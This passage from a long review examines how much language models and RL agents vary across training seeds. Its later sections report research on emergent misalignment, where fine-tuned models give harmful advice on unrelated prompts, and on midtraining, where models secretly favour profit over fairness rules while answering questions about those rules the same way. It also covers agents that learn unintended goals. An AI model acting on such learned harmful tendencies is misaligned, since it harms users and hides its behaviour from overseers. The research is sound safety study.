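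Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but part of this drop could come from how the score is calculated. Suppose one head attends only to the current token and another attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones. Their cosine similarity is 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt, although neither head has changed. Unlike the scores in the neuron studies, this one also doesn't subtract a baseline for unrelated heads, so 0.70 may not indicate a close match.

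Bali and colleagues tested whether unstable heads matter by removing heads one at a time and measuring the rise in perplexity. In later layers, removing a less stable head tended to raise perplexity more. The correlations within each layer were small and noisy, though, so this is weak evidence.

Trott examined a simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token, in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in every run, and their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. Their location varied more, and in the 14-million-parameter models they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The training procedure therefore largely determined when these heads formed, but their location depended partly on the run. Trott measured only attention patterns and did not test what the heads contribute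 to predictions.

### Shared features in rotated coordinates

Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Bali and colleagues found the stream more stable than the attention heads, but they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Two runs could store the same features in this stream along different directions. Suppose one run represents "plural" as (1, 0) and "past tense" as (0, 1), while the other uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A 90-degree rotation converts the first run's coordinates into the second's. If the weights that read from and write to the stream rotate to match, the model's output can stay the same.

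McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that independently trained transformers differ in essentially this way. The test uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder chooses which dictionary features are active, and its decoder adds up their directions. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to an interpretable feature. McCann's test has four steps:

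1. Train an autoencoder on the residual stream of one run.
2. Use it to reconstruct another run's activity on the same text.
3. Find the rotation that brings the second run's activity as close as possible to the first's.
4. Rotate the second run's activity and reconstruct it again.

McCann scores the reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activity, and negative for anything worse. Across nine runs of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, explained variance without the rotation was negative in the later layers and as low as −2.11. With the rotation, it was between 0.85 and 0.99. A transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to track nested brackets, gave similar results.

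The rotations looked random. In d dimensions, the distance between a rotation R and no rotation is √(2d − 2t), where t is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation t is close to zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance should be about √1024, or 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99. This shows that the two runs' coordinates are unrelated, but the best-fitting rotation between two networks with completely different features could look just as random.

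The good reconstructions are also weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. In the bracket model, McCann gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activity, and it still explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance. A rotation that aligns the main directions of variation could therefore allow good reconstruction even if the finer features differ.

A stricter test is whether each dictionary feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two runs was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after, depending on the layer. Rotation therefore accounts for a substantial part of the difference between these small models, but this doesn't show that their features are the same.

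### Autoencoders have seeds too

An autoencoder also starts from random weights, so two researchers can find different features in the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model, the data and its order fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

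By this rule, two autoencoders trained on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two larger autoencoders, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Autoencoders with larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features were less consistent than an older design that penalises total activity. Many unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so a single autoencoder probably misses some meaningful features.

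Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds account for most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activity and preserve the model's predictions. Most unstable features, those that don't recur, responded to rare surface details of the text and had little effect individually. But Gerasimov and colleagues argue that these features are more than noise, because different autoencoders can divide the same low-dimensional region of activity in different ways.

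Suppose a model represents the months as points on a circle. One autoencoder might represent the circle with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. None of the directions would count as shared under the 0.7 rule, although both autoencoders capture the same circle.

A shared autoencoder seed can instead make features look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed explains another group's success in matching features between layers.

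A similar problem may affect one of McCann's results. In the intermediate layers of different Pythia runs, at least 99% of dictionary directions had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, even before rotation, and the average similarity was above 0.9. This is hard to explain if the runs' coordinates differ by a random rotation, because the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.16. Autoencoders that started from the same weights and changed little during training could produce such close matches.

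Anyone who compares two models through autoencoders needs to train several autoencoders on each model as a control. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 42% of their features, a similar figure for two different models would be no evidence that the models differ.

### An algorithm that researchers can write down

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Small networks learn this task well, and researchers have worked out in detail how they do it. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, summarise the first such analysis, by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023. For inputs a and b, a modulus n and a frequency k, the network does the following:

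1. It places a and b on a circle, at angles 2πka/n and 2πkb/n.
2. It adds the two angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which is highest when c is correct.

The networks used between three and eight frequencies at once, because one frequency barely separates neighbouring answers. With modulus 59 and frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.994. Adding frequency 20 raises the correct answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbours' scores to 0.46. Answers three places away still score 1.94, so the network needs more frequencies to rule them out reliably.

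*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a second method, the pizza, and calls the original one the clock. The pizza method averages the positions of a and b instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, on the line through its centre at half the summed angle. It may fall on either side of the centre, but an absolute value removes this ambiguity. ReLU units can compute absolute values easily, whereas the clock method has to multiply its inputs. If a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, the average falls at the centre and carries no information, so the network must rely on other frequencies.

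Training settings affect which method a network learns, though the same network can contain both methods. The training procedure also affects how many frequencies a network uses. McCracken and colleagues found that a one-layer network without a trainable input embedding learns every available frequency, which is 29 for modulus 59. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and they could not explain why.

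Which handful a network learns depends on the run. McCracken and colleagues prove that m randomly chosen frequencies separate the correct answer from every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For modulus 59, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times larger requires only about two more frequencies. There are 118,755 ways to choose five of the 29 frequencies, so if each run's five were random, two runs would almost never have the same set.

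With a prime modulus, there is also little reason to expect training to favour any frequency, because relabelling the numbers by multiplying each one by the same factor can turn any frequency into any other. If the initial weights and training data are chosen without regard to which number is which, every frequency is equally likely. But with modulus 66, which has several factors, McCracken and colleagues found that their networks favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66 and so divide the numbers into exact groups by remainder.

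McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a rough group of answers that lie close together on its frequency's circle. Combining several frequencies gives the correct answer the highest score. On this account, clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

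To test this, they replaced the activity of neurons with fitted sine waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% across many architectures and settings, though the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. This is good evidence for the common pattern. But the pattern is an abstract description, so networks that share it can still differ in which frequencies they use and how they combine them.

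Researchers can also disagree about what a network computes. McCracken and colleagues describe two research teams that studied networks trained under identical conditions to combine permutations. One team concluded that the networks represented permutations as matrices and multiplied them, while the other found circuits based on exact groups of permutations. A reported difference in mechanism may therefore come from how researchers interpreted the networks rather than from the networks themselves.

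The way a network learns can affect how compactly it stores the same features. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared steady learning with grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. On modular addition and two other tasks, networks learned the same features either way, but their encodings differed in efficiency by up to a factor of ten. Mutlu's networks, which learned the same tasks in opposite orders, ended with similar accuracy but different representations.

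### Large-scale structure across four seeds

Runs may also share an overall organisation even if their individual parts don't match. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for such organisation in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. For each head and each token in a text, they calculated a susceptibility, which measures how the head affects the prediction of that token.

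The calculation uses small random changes to the weights that keep the overall loss low. If the changes to a head that worsen predictions in general also tend to make a particular token less likely, the susceptibility is negative and the head probably supports that token. A positive value suggests the head suppresses it. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and Wang and colleagues used a method called UMAP to plot tokens with similar values close together.

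The result was a long, thin shape with bands for different kinds of token, such as word starts, word ends and numbers. Repeated sequences separated from the rest as the model formed its induction heads. Tokens made of spaces and line breaks formed a "fin" that no one had noticed before. In all four seeds, the same kinds of token tended to occupy the same parts of the plot, and the shape developed in a similar way.

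This comparison is largely visual, and UMAP can distort distances and densities. A single direction also accounted for 95% of the variation in susceptibilities at the end of training, so a long, thin shape is unsurprising. The matching bands are better evidence than the shape, and they suggest that the heads together treat different kinds of tokens in similar ways in every run. They don't show that each head has a counterpart in the other runs.

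### How the similarity score affects the answer

The same two networks can look identical or unrelated, depending on how similarity is measured. Suppose both represent the same 100 independent features with equal strength. Each neuron in the first network carries a single feature, while a rotation in the second spreads every feature equally over all 100 neurons. No neuron in the first network has a correlation above 0.1 with any neuron in the second, so a comparison of individual neurons would find no matches. CKA ignores rotations, so it would give the networks a perfect score of 1.

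CKA can also miss real differences. Suppose two networks share one feature with variance 100, and each also has a feature with variance 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other. The usual linear form of CKA is then 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999. Two runs could differ completely in a low-variance feature that matters only for rare inputs and still get a nearly perfect score.

Neither score measures what the activity does. A more direct test is to remove the same component from both models and compare the effects. McCann did this with five runs of the bracket model that shared their input and output weights. After aligning the other four runs to the first as closely as possible, McCann removed each of ten components and used the effects in the first run to predict those in the others. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models' outputs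 were almost identical. Part of this mismatch may come from the alignment search, which may have paired the wrong components. If the pairing was correct, these runs reached the same answers while relying on their components to different degrees.

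## Repeated fine-tuning of one shared model

Few researchers can afford to pre-train a large language model many times, but fine-tuning one is cheap enough to repeat. The fine-tuned models all start from the same weights, so any difference between them must have arisen during fine-tuning. Behaviour they share is harder to interpret, because they may have inherited it from the pre-trained model or learned it from the fine-tuning data.

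McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT 100 times, each time with a new classifier on top. Only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples varied. All 100 models scored about 84% on ordinary held-out sentence pairs, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs with subject and object swapped.

### Where the BERT models differ

The swapped pairs come from HANS, a test set that checks whether a model relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. HANS has six main categories of example, and the runs were reasonably consistent on five of them. In the sixth, the second sentence rearranges words from the first, and this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy there ranged from 5%, which means the model followed the shortcut almost every time, to 55%, which is little better than the 50% expected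 from guessing.

Any two of the BERT models disagreed on an average of 6.9% of ordinary held-out pairs, although each was wrong on about 16%. Under Jordan's calibration argument, disagreement should roughly equal the error rate, as it did for image classifiers trained from scratch. The BERT models shared many of their errors, and all 100 were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 pairs. The shared starting weights probably explain part of this overlap. Another part comes from the test itself, since some of those 526 pairs arguably have incorrect labels, which count as errors for every model.

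According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that the 100 models fell into separate low-loss regions of weight space. Grouping the models by region gave essentially the same division as grouping them by their scores on the difficult HANS examples. One group made some use of syntax, while the other treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

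Starting from the same pre-trained weights therefore doesn't guarantee that fine-tuned models end in the same region. Copies of an image classifier that are trained separately after the first part of training usually stay linearly connected, but they are still learning the same task. The BERT models were learning a new task with a randomly initialised classifier, so the start of fine-tuning may have been another period when small differences mattered.

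### Accuracy and single predictions

Fine-tuning runs do not always score so similarly on ordinary pairs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. For the smaller model, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was only 0.21. The 15% of seeds that scored best on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on another set. For the larger model, the corresponding standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so about 86% of the variance in test accuracy reflected real differences in quality.

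Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, compared 13 tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each. The spread between runs varied enormously:

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Items on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 4.0% |
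| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| WiC (word meanings in context) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 79.0% | 12.21 | 23.8% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32.4% |

On the first three tasks, two runs again disagreed on fewer items than either got wrong. The large standard deviations further down probably reflect a few failed runs. On RTE, another task about whether one sentence implies another, average accuracy was 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Two runs at 47%, close to guessing, and three at 85% would produce nearly the same figures. Researchers had already seen BERT fine-tuning fail in some runs and succeed in others.

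Tasks with larger training sets tended to have only slightly less spread in accuracy (the correlation was −0.25), and MultiRC had a large spread despite its relatively large training set. No seed was best across the tasks.

Zhou and colleagues report that two runs on MRPC were both correct on only 52.3% of items, although average accuracy was 90.3%. The 52.3% figure is impossible, because two models that are each right on about 90% of items must both be right on at least 80%. The MRPC result is therefore not good evidence for the paper's conclusion that runs with similar accuracy can differ greatly on single predictions.

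Large seed effects also appear in recent models. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. After several weeks of comparing data sets and recipes, they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got these results:

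| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than any data or recipe effect they had measured. They estimate that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for a 1,000-question test. Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of at most about 1.1 points for equally good runs with this error rate, so test-set noise can't explain the gap.

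But three runs are too few to measure the spread well. The standard deviation of their scores was 4.4 points, but if scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2 to 28 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three may fail in this way, but this is a guess based on a single low score. Assuming the true standard deviation is 4.4 points, they calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per configuration. Detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

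The model reasoned almost entirely in Greek in all three runs, regardless of the seed, whereas the original models had never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 recorded cases. So the training procedure determined the language of reasoning, while accuracy and compliance with the answer format depended partly on the run.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained language models on insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored", while training on matched control data had no such effect. Later experiments produced this effect, known as emergent misalignment, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

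The size of the effect depends on the question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code and asked it eight questions in three formats each. Another language model rated how harmless the answers were, from 0 to 100, and the average rating for a question ranged from 74 to almost 100. Two fine-tunes can therefore seem to differ in misalignment only because researchers asked them different questions.

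The spread of the change is also puzzling, since a model could give bad financial advice and otherwise behave normally. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the broad one, in which the change spreads. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the broad solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits after the weights are disturbed.

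A version of the two-weight model shows how efficiency can favour the broad solution. Suppose the model's tendency to give harmful advice is w1·x1 + w2·x2. Every question has x1 = 2, and x2 is 1 for financial questions and 0 for all others. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning pushes the output on financial questions towards 1.

Gradient descent changes w1 twice as fast as w2, so it ends at (0.4, 0.2). The output is then 1 on financial questions and 0.8 on all others. The narrow solution, (0, 1), gives 1 on financial questions and 0 on all others, but it requires changing the weights more than twice as much. Gradient descent reaches it only if the training data also include non-financial questions with a target of 0. In this model the order of the data doesn't matter either, because all fine-tunes start from the same weights and every financial example pushes them in the same direction.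 Real networks are not linear, so their runs may still diverge.

### The search for a better-aligned solution

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different course of training could avoid the broad solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using learning-rate schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, lowered it and then restarted, or raised and lowered it repeatedly. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large difference in alignment score within such a pair would suggest that the better-scoring run had fit the data in a less harmful way.

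| Test questions | Largest difference in harmlessness | Correlation between loss and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 original questions | 17.0 points | 0.83 |
| 200 general user questions | 4.1 points | 0.51 |
| 320 questions about harmful subjects | 2.1 points | 0.75 |

The 17-point difference is probably mostly noise from the small number of questions. When Zhang and colleagues used only 24 questions from each of the larger sets, the largest differences rose to 19 and 16 points. With the full sets, they found no run that was clearly better aligned at an equal or lower loss. Runs that had learned the financial data more thoroughly were generally more harmful elsewhere.

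For this model and data set, the training loss predicted misalignment better than the training schedule did. But the search was small and could easily have missed a rare solution. The experiment also varied the schedule, which is part of the training procedure, so it doesn't measure how much misalignment varies between seeds.

The content of the data affected the result more clearly. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce alignment somewhat even without harmful intent in the data. It may also weaken what a model learned in its earlier safety training.

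### What the original model reveals in advance

Much of the unevenness between questions is predictable before the narrow fine-tuning begins. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three combinations of model, data and questions:

1. They recorded the original model's internal activations on each test question.
2. They measured how strongly each set of activations pointed along 150 random directions.
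3. They fitted a regression that used these measurements to predict the question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning.
4. They checked the predictions on questions left out of the fitting.

The regressions explained between 20% and 50% of the variance in scores. Activations from the instruction-tuned model, which was the one fine-tuned, and from its pre-trained predecessor worked about equally well. For general user questions, the typical prediction error was about 20 points, compared with 26.5 for always predicting the average.

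The regression explains variance between questions put to one fine-tuned model, not variance between fine-tunes. If a second run scored ten points lower on every question, a regression fitted to that run would explain just as much. The result therefore helps predict which questions will get harmful answers, but not whether one seed will produce a more harmful model than another. The activations may also mainly identify the subject of each question, which would help the regression because some subjects give more opportunity for harmful advice.

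The pre-trained model's answers were less informative. Across questions, its harmlessness scores correlated with those of the misaligned models at about 0.3 on average, which corresponds to about 9% of the variance. The pattern also changed with the fine-tuning data, so the pre-trained model alone doesn't determine it.

Zhang and colleagues then compared how fine-tuning changed the activations on training prompts and on test questions. The main directions of change on the training prompts could reconstruct the changes on the test questions with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. In one middle layer, the reconstruction was better for questions that the original model represented more like the training prompts. Overlap with the training prompts explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality in that layer, but only 26% in the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained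 3% in the middle layer. These results suggest that the harmful behaviour spreads partly along similarities the model had learned before fine-tuning.

### Shared heads and shared features

Fine-tunes on different harmful data also seem to use some of the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) examined three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each fine-tune, Haseeb and Tahir found the direction in the model's activity that best separated harmful answers from acceptable ones. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tune into the original model and measured how far this moved the activity along that direction.

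Three heads appeared in the top five for all three fine-tunes. With 368 heads to choose from, random selection would produce even one such head less than once in a thousand tries. To test whether the heads mattered, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five with those from the original model:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
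|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable across fine-tunes. Replacing one fine-tune's outputs at those heads with another's preserved between 59% and 119% of the heads' effect on the model's preference for harmful answers.

This is good evidence that the heads contribute to misalignment in these three models, although the final test used only nine prompts. It provides little information about run-to-run variance, because all three fine-tunes used the same seed. The added LoRA weights may have started from the same random values, which could have made the same heads more likely to change. The medical fine-tune also generated all the answers that Haseeb and Tahir used to find the directions, which may have made the models look more alike.

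A small informal experiment did vary the seed, fine-tuning a Llama and a Qwen model three times each on bad medical advice and listing the 200 internal features that changed most in each run. The three Llama lists had 145 features in common, and the three Qwen lists had 158. Ten features in each model had seemed relevant to misalignment in an earlier run. All ten Llama features appeared in all three Llama lists, but only five of the Qwen features appeared in all three Qwen lists. Most of the internal change therefore seems to recur across seeds, though a feature that looks important in one run may be less prominent in another.

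### How the form of the data affects the result

Misalignment can seem to appear and disappear suddenly. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The first phase made the model broadly misaligned, and about 40 safe examples in the second phase reversed most of the effect. The model then stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed, as though the safe training had made it resistant.

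But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to a similar length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. The apparent lasting effect of the model's training history depended on a superficial difference between the two data sets.

Earlier researchers had reported that the added weights suddenly change direction when a model becomes misaligned, which would be an internal sign of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw this change in the first phase but not in the later ones, so it did not reliably accompany the changes in behaviour.

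Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than its proponents have claimed. Their experiments support this most clearly for realignment, since they reproduced the original misalignment. The variation they found also comes from the training procedure rather than from chance. A description such as "fine-tuned on safe financial advice" omits answer length, so it may be too vague to predict the result even if every seed gives the same one.

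### Alignment midtraining

Some developers use alignment midtraining, which continues pre-training on documents about how AI systems behave or should behave, before the model learns to act as an assistant. They hope later training will then start from weights that make good behaviour more likely in situations the later data don't cover.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well-aligned actions, another was trained on the same number about systems that chose misaligned actions, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same kind of reasoning training, without any safety training.

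On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models scored in the expected order. The gaps between them were smaller on questions slightly further from the documents. In most tests of open-ended conversation, the model with good examples and the model with bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model with neither. On tasks that required acting over several steps, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

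Some results were the opposite of what one would expect. On a test of concern for long-term human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI. OpenAI suggests that documents about either kind of behaviour may make alignment more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. The difference could also be due to chance. OpenAI trained only one model of each kind, so it is hard to tell an effect of the documents from ordinary variation between models.

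In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a more controlled test around a fictional shipping business. The model had to assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. Midtraining documents described AI dispatchers that followed one of these principles. The final fine-tuning used 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. In a second version, 2% of the examples (164) showed the dispatcher choosing profit over the charter.

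For GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, the share of test cases in which it followed the charter against profit was:

| Midtraining documents | Only ambiguous examples | 2% of examples favour profit |
|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the midtraining documents largely determined which principle the model followed. The 164 clear examples removed most of that effect, even though midtraining had used 190 million tokens. The result was less extreme in the reverse test, where 2% of the examples favoured the charter. The model midtrained on documents about profit then chose profit in 46% of cases, down from 92%, and followed the charter in 38%.

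One of the two charter-trained models followed the charter in 90% of test cases and the other in 13%, but they hardly differed in conversation, so a developer who only asked them about their principles would have missed the difference. Their answers about the charter's rules were about equally accurate, and they were about equally likely to express a preference for following rules over maximising profit.

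The effect of midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but two of its seven clauses never affected the choice, GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses in 53% of relevant cases after charter midtraining, compared with 19% after unrelated midtraining. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the figures were 37% and 26%.

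### Whether the data matter more than the seed

Most of these figures come from one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues repeated the final fine-tuning five times for only one set-up, based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with a small amount of midtraining. Their control models also give a rough idea of how large chance effects are. The team trained four controls from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and four from the 27-billion-parameter version, each on a different amount of unrelated text. This text should have had little influence on the choice between the charter and profit.

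After ambiguous fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter controls followed the charter in 18% to 29% of cases, and the 27-billion-parameter controls in 26% to 43%. With 3,000 decisions per model, sampling error would normally be about one point. Differences in the amount of unrelated text may explain some of the spread, but these ranges suggest that differences of about ten points can arise without any relevant change to the data.

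The largest effects of midtraining are much bigger than that. After midtraining on 50 million tokens, the smaller Gemma followed the charter in 65% of cases when the text was about the charter and 22% when it was unrelated. With 5 million tokens, the larger Gemma's rates were 48% and 40%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The controls varied less when a few of the fine-tuning examples favoured one principle over the other. When 2% of the examples favoured profit, the smaller controls followed the charter in 6% to 9% of cases and the larger ones in 4% to 10%. Part of this narrowing is unavoidable, because scores so close to zero have little room to vary. But when 2% favoured the charter instead, the larger controls also moved closer together, to between 79% and 85%.

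## Repeated reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the training examples stay the same whatever the model does. RL makes rewarded behaviour more likely, which changes the attempts the model learns from next, so a chance event early in training can affect the rest of the run.

### How chance can fix a habit

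Suppose a model can solve a task in two equally good ways, A and B, and at first chooses each half the time. Both always earn the same reward, and each reward moves the probability of the chosen way a tenth of the distance towards 1. If p is the probability of A, the updates are:

after A: p ← p + 0.1(1 − p)

after B: p ← p − 0.1p

If the first choice is A, p rises to 55%. Ten As in a row would raise it to 83%. The average change in p is always zero, because A is chosen with probability p and so the upward and downward steps cancel on average. But nothing pulls p back towards 50%, so it moves randomly until it is close to 0 or 1. The average of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the start and 0 once a habit is fixed, shrinks by 1% per step and is below 0.002 after 500 steps. By then nearly every run has settled on one habit, by symmetry half on A and half on B.

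Training on a fixed data set with equal numbers of As and Bs would counteract drift. Under the same update rule, a model that had drifted to 60% would move back toward 50% by an average of one percentage point per step.

A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expected most safety-relevant path dependence to come from this feedback loop. Ordinary pre-training lacks the loop, because a model's predictions don't change which text it sees next. RL has it by default, and the commenter expected methods that use a model's own written reasoning to bring it into language models. Another forum user speculated that developers could use the loop by giving a model influence over its future training data, so that it settles into habits they want. Neither measured how strong the effect is.

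The loop is weaker in some common methods than in the two-action example. Most of the language-model experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed with habit A, one succeeds with habit B and four fail. Each success has an advantage of about 0.94, so A gets three times as much total reinforcement as B. But if all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the drift stops, perhaps before either habit has become dominant.

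The same rule can also preserve a mistake. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained a model to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. When all its attempts at a prompt made the same wrong choice, they received the same reward, so GRPO gave no signal to correct them.

### Agents that learn different goals

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns to competently pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, which may go unnoticed until the environment changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape. Runs with other seeds gave the same result.

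Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the preference can change with the seed. They simplified the maze, which cut training from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents across several experiments. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents and changed only the seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes.

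A competent agent took about four steps to reach an object, while one that moved at random took 96. Agents on their way to one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated choosing an object in 80% of tests as a full preference.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several competent agents had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. Most of them remained competent, so their ability to reach an object was a poor predictor of which object they would choose.

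The likely cause is that the agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent could therefore find the yellow line through either channel. One that relied on the red channel would tend to miss a green line but still see a yellow gem.

To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, though many had no strong preference. Those that preferred red were somewhat less competent. The agents' preferences between red and green explained 56% of the variance in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Colour channels therefore account for much, but not all, of the difference between agents.

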